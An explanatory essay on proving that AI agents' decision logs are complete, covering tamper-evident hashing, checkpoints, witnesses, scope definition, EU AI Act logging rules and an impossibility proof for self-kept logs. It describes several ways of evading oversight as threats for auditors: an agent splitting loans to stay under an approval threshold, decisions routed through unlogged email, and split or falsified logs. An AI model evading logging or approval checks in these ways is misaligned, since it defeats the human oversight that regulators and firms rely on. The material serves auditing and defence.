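# Proving that a log of AI decisions is complete

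## What a decision log is and what tamper evidence proves

A decision log is a record, made as events happen, of the decisions a computer system takes or proposes and of who or what authorised them. Cryptography can make such a log tamper-evident, so a reader can detect later changes to its entries. Tamper evidence supports a claim of integrity, that the entries have not changed since they were written, but not a claim of completeness, that the log has an entry for every decision it is supposed to cover.

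A bank might use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with a language model, to handle loan applications. It might tell its regulator that a loan officer approves every decision on a loan above €10,000, and offer the agent's decision log as proof. It may also want to show this proof to other banks. Human review takes time, so a bank that suspects its competitors have dropped it has a reason to do the same, even if only to answer applicants as quickly. The banks might all prefer to keep human review if each could check that the others had kept it.

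### What an entry holds

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies Oathpost, a service that sits between AI agents and the tools they use, such as databases and e-mail. Before each use of a tool, the agent's software requests a ruling from Oathpost, which can be to allow the use, deny it, or wait for a human to approve it. The log entry for each ruling contains the details of the request, the result of every policy rule, the version of the policy in force, and a unique identifier that lets an auditor match the request with its record. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a similar design for personal computers. Each PunkGo entry contains a sequence number, a timestamp, the name of the human or agent who acted, the kind of action, and its target. PunkGo can also hold a risky action until a person approves it.

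The entries about people matter most for the bank's claim. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, lists human interventions among the events that should trigger an entry, according to a summary by the German engineering association VDE. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet final. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events.

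### Hashes and the hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, which both Oathpost and PunkGo use, produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who has kept only a document's hash can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original.

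In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. Write e_i for the i-th entry, h_i for its hash, H for the hash function and || for joining two strings end to end. Then

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. The newest hash depends on every entry so far and on their order.

Suppose the bank's log holds four decisions:

1. €20,000 to applicant A. The agent recommends the loan, officer Ruiz approves.
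2. €35,000 to applicant B. The agent grants the loan, no reviewer.
3. €15,000 to applicant C. The agent recommends refusal, officer Ruiz approves.
4. €60,000 to applicant D. The agent grants the loan, no reviewer.

Entries 2 and 4 contradict what the bank told the regulator. Before handing the log over, somebody at the bank changes "no reviewer" in entry 2 to "officer Ruiz approves". An inspector who recomputes the chain from the text of the entries finds this:

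| Entry | Hash on file | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 | h1 | yes |
| 2 | h2 | h2′ | no |
| 3 | h3 | h3′ | no |
| 4 | h4 | h4′ | no |

Entries 3 and 4 fail although nobody changed their text, because the altered hash of entry 2 feeds into theirs. Correcting h2 alone would only move the first bad link to entry 3, because the h3 on file was computed from the old h2.

But the bank can correct all three. Hashes are quick to compute and this chain uses no secret, so the bank can store h2′, h3′ and h4′ and present a log in which every link is valid. *Verifiable data structures*, a guide from Certificate Transparency, the project that runs public logs of website certificates, likewise warns that without a record of earlier hashes, the operator of such a log could recalculate its whole hash tree around a tampered record and nobody could tell.

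*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) gives an early answer to this problem, a scheme to protect the log of a machine that an intruder might later capture. The machine links its entries in a hash chain and authenticates each one with a secret key. After each entry, it hashes the key to get the next key and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives later finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, so he cannot forge older entries. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can check the whole log. An earlier conference paper by Schneier and Kelsey, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the scheme in full.

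This protects the log against intruders, but much less against its owner, because a bank that runs the logging machine from the start can keep a copy of the first key. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses the harder case, in which the party that writes and signs the log is itself untrusted. Its solution relies on outside auditors, who collect signed summaries of the log as it grows and later demand proof that the log still matches those summaries.

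### Checkpoints and truncation

Such a summary, now usually called a checkpoint, is a signed statement of how many entries the log holds and the hash that summarizes them. If the regulator received the checkpoint "4 entries, h4" before the edit, it can detect the change because the rewritten log ends in h4′. The bank's signature makes it hard for the bank to deny having issued the checkpoint.

Detecting truncation, the removal of the newest entries, requires a checkpoint even more than detecting alteration does. Suppose the bank deletes entry 4 instead of altering entry 2. The hashes h1, h2 and h3 don't change, and every remaining link verifies, because no earlier hash depends on entry 4. The shortened log is byte for byte identical to the original log before the fourth decision, so an inspector who has only the log cannot tell from it that an entry is missing.

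Shaw showed that accidents can produce the same result. Oathpost normally waits until its database has written an entry to disk before it answers the agent. For a control experiment, Shaw switched the database to a mode that confirms entries slightly before they reach the disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that had already gone out to clients vanished from the log, at least one in every run, and every chain still verified. Shaw knew about the losses only because the test clients kept their own list of the decisions they received. In five runs with the normal setting, nothing went missing. All this happened on one laptop, so the count is weak evidence of how often such losses occur in practice, but verification would miss them on any machine because of how the formula works.

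A regulator who holds the checkpoint "4 entries, h4" can tell that the fourth entry is missing. But a checkpoint doesn't protect entries added after it. If the bank sends one every midnight, it can delete this afternoon's entries before tonight's checkpoint without contradicting anything the regulator holds. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, therefore requires a firm that publishes checkpoints to declare a maximum interval between them, so that a late checkpoint is a warning. The draft also forbids the firm to claim extra assurance for entries newer than the last checkpoint an independent party has confirmed.

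Checkpoints reveal how many entries the log has and how often the firm reports, but nothing about the loans or the applicants, so even a competing bank could hold them.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

To show the regulator that entry 2 sits under h4 in a plain chain, the bank must also hand over entries 3 and 4. In a real log, that could mean millions of later entries. Crosby and Wallach report that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one randomly chosen event is in it, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

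The saving comes from arranging the hashes as a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row covers the two below it. For the bank's four entries it looks like this:

```
          R4
        /    \
     N12      N34
     / \      / \
   L1   L2  L3   L4
```

L1 is the hash of entry 1, N12 is the hash of L1 and L2 joined together, and the root R4 is the hash of N12 and N34. The checkpoint now carries R4 in place of h4. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the standard definition. It also puts one byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

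An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the tree. To prove that entry 3 is there, the bank sends the entry with L4 and N12. The regulator hashes the entry to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34, and compares the result with the R4 in the checkpoint. The proof needs only two hashes and reveals nothing about the other three loans. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. In Zhang's system, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, which is fourteen hashes of 32 bytes each.

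A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the regulator holds a checkpoint from when the log had three entries. The root at that time, R3, was the hash of N12 and L3. The bank now presents R4 and sends N12, L3 and L4. The regulator computes the old root from N12 and L3, and the new root from all three values. If the results match R3 and R4, the first three entries are the same in both logs. If the bank had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the original N12 would produce only R3 and the changed N12 only R4, so the bank could not send a single value that produced both.

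When a certificate log accepts a submission, it returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to include the entry within a fixed time. Whoever holds the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof. If applicant D had held such a receipt for entry 4, the bank could not have quietly dropped the entry, even between two checkpoints.

### Different logs for different readers

None of this stops the bank from keeping two logs and extending both. It can show the unaltered one to its outside auditor and the one with the altered entry 2 to the regulator. Each then receives an internally consistent series of checkpoints. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log operator can evade their auditing this way, and conclude that clients must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address the problem.

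Readers can catch a split view by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints that each cover four entries but have different roots cannot both come from one honest log, so the signed pair is sufficient evidence of dishonesty. Crosby and Wallach proposed that clients pass the log's signed commitments to several auditors, or that the logger publish them where everyone sees the same ones. They had to assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

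More recent systems rely on witnesses to compare checkpoints. Witnesses are servers that add their own signatures to a checkpoint. As transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains, a witness signs only after verifying that the new checkpoint is consistent with those it signed before. In the *tlog cosignature* specification's example, a cosigned checkpoint is only a few lines of text, containing the log's name, its size (20,852,163 entries), the root hash, and the signatures of the log and the witness. A reader can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting any inclusion proof.

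A bank with two logs can produce a valid consistency proof for each, so a witness that checks only the proof it receives will sign both. Mih requires the witness to compare each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted, and to treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. Under the draft, a witness that the bank operates does not count. Deceiving a reader who can consult several independent witnesses is much harder than lying to one regulator, because the bank would have to control or isolate every witness the reader might consult.

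### The decision that never enters the log

Suppose the honest log is restored with its four entries, and the agent then makes a fifth decision, approving €80,000 for applicant E without a reviewer. The software writes no entry for it. The four hashes still link up, the root still matches the one in the regulator's checkpoint, inclusion proofs work for all four entries, and every witness has signed the same root. The numbering has no gap either, because entries get their numbers when they are written, so the next decision the bank logs becomes number 5.

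The regulator had a trace of entry 4 before it was truncated, but it has no trace of the loan to applicant E, which was never logged. Every check uses only the recorded entries and their hashes, and these are identical whether the bank made four decisions or five. Omission before writing is therefore a different kind of failure from alteration, truncation and split views, and a better hash function or more witnesses would not help detect it.

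Crosby and Wallach note that insiders may want to carry out unlogged activities, but their guarantees begin only once a client has correctly inserted an event, so they trust the client for that step. At the bank, the client is the agent's software, which belongs to the same firm as the log. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure protects entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. If the bank itself is under suspicion, it has controlled the machine from the start, so no entries predate the takeover. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces Kelsey's caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

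Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit for AI agents in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*. They point out that a verifier may authenticate every available record and still have no grounds to call the account complete, because checking those records does not reveal which records should exist. Mih's draft promises completeness only for the sequence of entries that the checkpoints cover. Mih states that a witnessed checkpoint does not rule out the possibility that a firm failed to append some of its records or is keeping a second log that it has shown to nobody.

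## What it means for a decision log to be complete

The unlogged loan to applicant E makes the bank's log incomplete only if the log was meant to cover that loan. Every log has a scope, meaning the actors, systems, period and kinds of decision it is meant to cover. The log is complete relative to that scope when it has an entry for every decision made within the scope.

In symbols, write D(S) for the decisions within scope S that took place, and L(S) for the decisions within S that the log describes. Completeness means that D(S) is a subset of L(S). Occurrence, the property that everything in the log really happened, is the reverse: L(S) is a subset of D(S). Integrity, accuracy and retention are different again, as the ways in which the bank could fail each of them show:

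| Property | What it requires | How the bank could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every decision in scope has an entry | The software writes no entry for the loan to E |
| Occurrence | Every entry describes a real decision | The log has a loan to someone who never applied |
| Integrity | Entries stay as they were when written | Somebody edits entry 2 a week later |
| Accuracy | Entries describe the decision correctly | The software writes "officer Ruiz approves" at the outset, though nobody reviewed the loan |
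| Retention | Entries stay available for the required time | The bank deletes its March entries in May |

Official documents don't always distinguish integrity from completeness. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European logging standard also known as prEN 18229-1, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", a definition it takes from an older information security standard. A vendor who promises "log integrity" may mean only that the hash chain verifies, while a customer who knows the standard could take it as a promise that nothing is missing. Financial auditors already treat occurrence and completeness as separate questions.

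The retention row also shows why a claim of completeness needs a date, since a log that was complete in March may not be in June. Wu and Zhang include the date in their definition of scope, along with the name of the person or body doing the checking. Their assessment has three possible results: complete within scope, incomplete, and unknown. To report "incomplete", the checker must identify a particular record that was due and show that it is not among the available records. An unsuccessful search isn't enough, because it may have missed the record. The result is "unknown" if the checker can't show that a record is missing and also can't show that the list of due records is complete. Wu and Zhang apply the scheme only to invented cases, so nobody yet knows how often a real firm could get a result other than "unknown".

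### What "every consequential decision" leaves open

Suppose the bank announces that it logs every consequential decision, and that its March log has 400 entries, one for each application above €10,000 that the agent granted or refused. The announcement is neither true nor false until somebody chooses a reading:

| Reading | Decisions in scope | Entries | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's grants and refusals above €10,000 in March | 400 | 400 | yes |
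| The same, for loans of any size | 2,400 | 400 | no |
| The same as the first, plus each interest rate the agent set | 650 | 400 | no |
| The same as the first, plus the bank's car-loan subsidiary | 900 | 400 | no |
| The same as the first, but for March and April | 790 | 400 | no |

"Decision" is hard to define because an agent makes many small choices before making a large one. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, describes decisions as discrete choices or actions that a system takes alone or with a human in the loop. It gives the examples of approving a transaction and triggering an alert. By that description, a single loan application might involve thirty decisions, so the bank needs to name the stage it counts, such as the final grant or refusal.

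"Consequential" is even harder to apply, because people often learn only afterwards which decisions mattered. A small change to the agent's scoring formula might look like maintenance but alter thousands of loans. The ISO/IEC draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that the answer can change later. A firm can log nearly everything and sort it afterwards, or it can use a measurable proxy, such as the amount of money involved. A proxy lets the firm count the decisions in scope, but it will misjudge some cases, since refusing a family a €9,000 loan may do more damage than refusing a company €90,000.

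A log also needs rules for which organisations and dates it covers. If Ruiz approves a loan on 31 March and the money leaves on 2 April, the loan belongs to March in a log of approvals and to April in a log of payments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore requires anyone making a claim about an agent to fix the claim's scope before looking at the records.

### Ways a log falls short

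Sometimes the network loses a record on its way to the log. If the software numbered its records before sending them, a log that receives records 0 and 2 shows that record 1 is missing. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a Futurium post by a developer of a tool for signed agent records, describes this check and adds an end marker, which helps to expose a missing last record. The method works only if the software created and numbered the record.

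If nobody set up logging for a channel, decisions made through it leave no such gap. The bank's agent might be able to grant a loan either through the lending system, which is connected to the log, or by emailing the payments desk, which isn't. If it sends the email, the loan goes unlogged even though nothing has malfunctioned. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) lists similar blind spots, including tools whose inner workings are opaque and people who carry information from one screen to another.

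A log can omit decisions when one entry covers a batch. "Officer Ruiz approves batch 17" is a complete record of one approval, but if the batch held 200 loans and the entry doesn't list them, the log is missing 200 loan decisions. A single approval can cover a batch if it identifies what is being approved. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, one approval can cover several documents that an agent will email, provided the approval names the recipient and the hash of every attachment.

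An agent can avoid the threshold by splitting a loan. The bank promised human approval for loans above €10,000, so the agent can lend applicant D €60,000 without approval by making six loans of exactly €10,000. None of these loans is in scope, so the log is complete without them. The bank could instead apply the threshold to the total one applicant receives within, say, 90 days, but it would have to record the small loans as well to compute that total.

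The bank may also be using AI systems it has not declared. For example, a branch manager may have started scoring applicants with a separate AI tool that has no connection to the log. The log could then be complete for the agent even though the bank's statement about its lending is false. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction between verifying what a state has declared and finding what it hasn't.

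The hardest failure to notice is a decision made elsewhere and logged later. For example, staff might settle a loan in a private chat with another model, then type the application into the official system, where Ruiz clicks "approve". Comparing the number of loans with the number of entries reveals nothing wrong, because the loan has an entry. But the entry describes a review that didn't take place, and the actual decision, made in the chat, isn't logged. Wu and Zhang separately record when an event happened, when somebody created the record, and when the checker first received it. A long delay between the first two times would be a warning here, but only if whoever typed the entry gave the true time of the decision.

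A gap in a log doesn't show why the record is missing. Wu and Zhang note that the event may have happened where the software couldn't detect it, that the software may have detected it without writing a record, that the record may have been lost, or that it may exist where the checker has no access. More than one of these explanations can apply.

### Hard cases

Whether a log is complete depends on which decisions it is meant to cover. Suppose the bank's head of lending uses a private account to ask a chatbot whether to stop lending to restaurants. The chatbot recommends stopping, and she gives the order the next morning. If the log covers only "decisions by the bank's AI systems", it can omit the chatbot's advice and still be complete. If it covers any decision that an AI proposed, the omission makes it incomplete, but the bank may have no way to find out about the advice. Logging the order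 itself is more workable. Lending policy changes take effect through channels the bank owns, so the bank can log every change and require whoever makes it to declare any AI advice they used. An outsider could then check whether the log includes every policy change, but would still have to trust the declarations.

Suppose next that the agent ranks five repayment plans and Ruiz picks the first. The ISO/IEC draft lists recommendations under a system's outputs and human-in-the-loop choices under its decisions, so a log limited to one kind would omit either the ranking or Ruiz's choice. The entry should hold both, with the ranking as Ruiz saw it. Even then, it may not show whether Ruiz exercised any judgment. Janssen argues that a record can show whether a human was able to intervene only if it includes the authority that person held and the time available at the moment of decision. A complete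 log could show that Ruiz took the top option all 300 times, in four seconds each, which would be good evidence against the bank's claim of human control.

An agent can also decide not to act. In one of Wu and Zhang's examples, a refused request leaves four records: the request, the exact action under consideration, the ruling and the refusal. The log has no record of execution, but this is not a gap because nothing was executed. They add that the lack of an execution record doesn't prove a refusal either, so the refusal needs its own record. CEN's draft goes further and counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. This rule is usable because it is limited to expected changes. A loan application creates an expectation of an answer, so every application should end in a grant, a refusal or an entry that it is still open. If an agent watches 80,000 accounts for fraud and freezes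 none of them, it could be counted as making no decisions, one decision or 80,000, so the scope has to include a rule for counting them, such as one decision per alert.

A bank's log of its AI agent's decisions can be complete and still miss most of the refusals if a contractor's model rejects a third of the applicants before the agent sees them. Defining the log's scope by function instead of by company, for example as every application made under the bank's name, would include those refusals and any decisions made by a subsidiary. The bank would then need a contract that gives it the contractor's log.

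Finally, a permission may never lead to anything. Wu and Zhang follow an approved request to disable a service principal, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person, in an outside identity system. The agent's software sends the request at time 7, and a status report at time 12 gives the outcome as unknown. Their rules require a record of the final result by time 30. At time 31 that record is missing, so the account of this action is incomplete, even though it includes the approval, the request and the status report. The result arrives at time 40. The account is complete when it is reassessed at time 41, but the missed deadline stays on file. At the bank, "officer Ruiz approves" records an approval, not a payment, so a regulator who counted approvals as loans would include some that the bank never paid out.

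### What EU law and the draft standards require

EU law requires logging, but for most systems it doesn't define which events a complete log must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events "relevant for" identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and monitoring its operation. Two engineers could derive quite different lists of events from those purposes.

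The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For this, the law requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. An inspector can count the uses, but the log doesn't have to include input that led to no match, so it could meet the minimum without showing how many people the system scanned.

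Two other articles deal with retention. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to keep the logs their systems generate for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* gives the same six-month minimum. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, a limit that the European Commission's *Article 26* page confirms for deployers. A bank could therefore comply with Article 26(6) while holding none of its contractor's logs. Under either article, a firm that keeps all its logs is not in breach merely because they record little.

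These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026, citing late standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date can remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it allows the Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for Annex I products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

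Technical standards could have supplied the missing list of events, but the two relevant ones are still drafts. According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 is meant to tie it to the AI Act, so that firms following it can presume they comply. Zhao and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 24970 was still at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists the European version as a final draft too. The consultation on prEN 18229-1 ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards institute ISS. At the end of September, prEN 18229-1 was under approval, with publication listed for May 2027, about six months before the first deadline.

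The ISO/IEC draft that went to a vote in November 2025 requires firms to select which events to log according to risk, and to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. It names triggers such as human interventions, software errors and user requests, but has no fixed list. Under CEN's draft, logs likewise record events by "pre-defined criteria", and the provider determines the appropriate level of traceability. The draft explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning well enough to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. That definition covers one AI system at a time, so a branch manager's undeclared tool would not appear as a gap in the agent's log.

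The documentation duty is still useful. Once a provider has written down its criteria, an inspector can compare the log with them and can also challenge the criteria themselves. Such challenges matter because, as Wu and Zhang point out, a profile can be completely covered even if it omits a useful stage. The Futurium post argues that Article 12 in effect requires proof that nothing was quietly dropped, but its author concedes that the text doesn't say this. Janssen and Zhao and colleagues read the article more narrowly, as a duty to record that doesn't settle what the records must be able to prove, and the wording supports them.

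### How wide the scope should be

A draft roadmap for AI agents by Maybury, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, advises logging all interactions. This wide scope seems safer because a firm couldn't avoid logging by splitting loans to stay under a threshold, and there would be no argument about which decisions were consequential. But somebody checking the log would need to know how many interactions there were. For one chosen attempt at an action, Wu and Zhang can list the seven records that are due and find all seven. Whether the records are complete for "every attempt" in the same period is "unknown" unless some source can enumerate the attempts. Wide logging also costs money, slows the system down and collects personal data about people who may never be party to a dispute.

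Zhao and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their imaginary firm claims that a person approves every external email. They narrow the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of one written policy. The firm's mail gateway can list those emails, so an auditor can count them. But an employee who wants to avoid approval can paste the document into the body of the email. The narrower claim would still be true, and the longer the rule is in force, the more people will have learned what it doesn't cover.

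The best way to reduce this conflict is to define scope by effects rather than by systems. The bank can count "every loan paid from the bank's accounts in March, whoever or whatever decided it" as well as it can count "every loan the agent granted". Moving the decision to a contractor, a chatbot or a private conversation doesn't take the loan out of scope, because the money still leaves the same accounts. Refusals move no money, so they need a different count, which incoming applications can provide. Advice, delays and informal changes of priority often leave no effect that anyone can count. The bank should log those too, without claiming that the record of them is complete.

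The bank should publish its chosen boundary before the period begins. Wu and Zhang insist on this order so that nobody can pick rules to suit the existing records. The bank should also report what happens just outside the boundary. If loans between €9,000 and €10,000 triple in the month after the approval rule starts, the regulator has good reason to ask for those files too.

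## Why a log cannot vouch for its own completeness

Even if the bank has published the scope of its log and the regulator has confirmed that every hash verifies, the regulator still needs to know whether anything within that scope is missing. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues proved that the bank's own records can never show that nothing is missing. The proof is only a few lines long, so any disagreement would mostly be about its premises.

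### The verdicts and the premises

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records it needs and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails this test at once. For a claim that every action in scope met some policy, there are three possible verdicts:

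- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records capture every action in scope, and each action conforms to the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records. In the model, if an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval counts as coming from the account's holder.

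These premises favor the auditor more than real conditions do. In practice, gateways have bugs, people share passwords, and firms sometimes invent entries. This makes the negative result stronger, because an auditor who can't confirm completeness under these premises has no better chance under worse conditions. Some systems rely on even stronger assumptions. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes an audit trail for AI-assisted work, assumes that the software records events honestly, so its guarantee doesn't cover events that were never written to the log.

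In this model, a world is one possible history of the period, including all the records it leaves. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. A sound rule may return "undecidable" whether the claim is true or false.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the bank claims that a person approved every loan above €10,000 that its agent granted in March. Here are two worlds that fit the model:

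| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans the agent granted | F and G | F, G and H |
| Loans a person approved | F and G | F and G |
| Entries in the bank's log | F and G | F and G |
| The bank's claim | true | false |

A rule that reads only the log receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, a sound rule has to return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues state this as a lemma for any two worlds that leave the same records but differ on whether the claim is true.

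A sound rule therefore can't return "supported" from a log alone, however long or detailed the log is. If the claim is false in the world that produced the log, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the same world could have contained one extra loan that nobody approved and that the bank left out of the log, because the model allows omissions. The log would be identical but the claim would be false, so by the lemma a sound rule can't return "supported" for that log.

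The same argument applies to some records that the bank doesn't write. Suppose the security department runs a server that issues approvals and keeps an accurate log of them. If the agent can grant a loan without contacting the server, an unapproved loan won't change the server's log either. Zhao and colleagues' result covers every case where a violation could occur without changing the independent records that the rule uses.

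Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help either, because they are computed from the entries and are the same wherever the entries are the same. In both worlds the bank signs entries F and G, and an outside witness confirms a log with two entries. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent's software kept a hash chain over its own log, and the chain still verified after researchers had introduced omissions and false entries.

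Even loans F and G are less certain than they appear in the table if only the bank recorded their approval. Under the model, the bank cannot invent loans, but its software can still write "officer Ruiz approves" when Ruiz never saw the application. The same records could therefore exist even if nobody approved F. If the policy requires a person to approve each loan, a sound rule needs an independent record of the approval, including the details that determine what the loan does, such as the amount and the recipient.

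The bank might claim only that its log has an entry for every loan in scope, approved or not. That claim is also true in World 1 and false in World 2, so the same proof applies.

### Why refuting the claim is easier

The verdict "contradicted" is much easier to reach. Suppose the policy requires an approval for every loan, the records show that the agent made loan H, and the complete log of approvals has none for H. Given those records, the claim must be false, no matter how many other loans are unaccounted for.

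The log of approvals has to be complete because the violation is a missing approval. If the approval server lost an hour of its records, the approval for H might have been among them. To refute the bank's claim, the regulator therefore has to rely on the completeness of another record, kept by someone else. The model includes the assumption that this record is complete where it needs to be, but a real regulator would have to check.

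One counterexample can also disprove a claim that the log itself is complete. Applicant E could produce a letter confirming the €80,000 loan that has no entry. If the regulator can establish that the letter is genuine and that the agent made the loan, the log is incomplete. An earlier checkpoint makes this easier to prove because it fixes what the log contained, although it can't help prove that a log is complete. Without the checkpoint, the bank could add the missing entry once the letter surfaced and say it had always been there.

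Letters from applicants can't support the claim in the same way. Even if a thousand applicants produce letters and every letter matches an entry, another applicant may never have written in. To support the claim, we need independent records that would have revealed any violation, whichever loan it involved.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues define three results, which have the same asymmetry. An assessor can reach "incomplete" by establishing one gap, but to reach "complete" she needs a full list of the records that were due. She can't compile this list from the records she received, because the list would then match the log no matter how many records were missing.

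The result gives conditions that are necessary for support but may not be sufficient. Zhao and colleagues point out that an auditor may also need a gateway that no action can bypass. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft on recording access to databases, describes a gateway that issues a receipt for each access that passes through it, but a program that reaches the database by another path produces no receipt. The draft therefore calls for a second record of activity from the database itself.

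### The March email case

Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. They made up the records for teaching and didn't run an agent, so the example explains the verdicts but doesn't show how often real firms would receive each one.

The firm now claims only that its agent followed a written policy whenever it emailed an attachment to an outside address in March. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the email goes out. A grant is a permission that specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent, the authorization server that issues the grants, and the mail gateway each keep their own log. The case has five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

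In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, but it also lets the agent email any address, even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true.

State B concerns an email labelled tx-19. The agent's log includes a grant for it. The server's log shows that the user Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email met the policy. Proving the claim about March would require the same match for every other delivery.

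In state C, the agent's log contains an email, tx-23, sent to a press address. The entry shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window under Alvarez's account, but it doesn't identify a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period when a grant could have been issued, and it contains no grant that covers the email. These records contradict the March claim. Alvarez may well have meant to approve the email, but the verdict concerns only whether the required grant existed.

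State D shows why the server's log has to be complete. The agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. The grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues say that reporting a violation would be an error, and they treat the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Such a loss needs some penalty, because otherwise a firm that expects a verdict of "contradicted" could improve its position by losing the relevant hour of records.

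In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged path, or the log may have dropped its entry. A person may also have used the account, in which case the email is outside the claim's scope and the log correctly omits it. The server has no grant for the email, but the verdict on it is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

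Even an accurate independent record can fail to prove an omission if it doesn't identify the sender. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway record which program sent each email. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would also work.

### Can a log give away its own gaps?

Numbering the entries does not get around the proof, because a missing entry does not always leave a missing number. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that firms register their agents' actions with an independent custodian, and treats a gap in the numbering as evidence that somebody suppressed a record. Under the draft, either the firm numbers the records before it submits them, or the custodian numbers them as they arrive. In the first case, a firm that never submits an action can give the next record the number that action would have had. In the second, the custodian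 never assigns the action a number. Accidental losses can also leave no gap. When Shaw's test system lost seven decisions in crashes, the numbers in every surviving chain were still consecutive.

Tax inspectors have found deliberate omissions in the sales records of shops and restaurants. According to the OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013), some cash register software deletes sales and renumbers the rest, so an unbroken sequence doesn't rule out fraud. A decade later, Australia's Serious Financial Crime Taskforce found businesses still using such tools (*SFCT electronic sales suppression tools*, 2023).

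In Germany, a tamper-proof security module assigns transaction numbers instead of the cash register. The regulation, published by the federal justice ministry, requires the numbers to be assigned so that gaps are recognisable. This makes renumbering much harder. But as the BSI, Germany's information security agency, explained when the law was in draft, the register must start a new transaction with the module for each sale, so a sale that never reaches the module gets no number. A firm's omissions can be detected from numbers issued by an outsider only if the firm has to obtain each number before it can choose to leave the action out.

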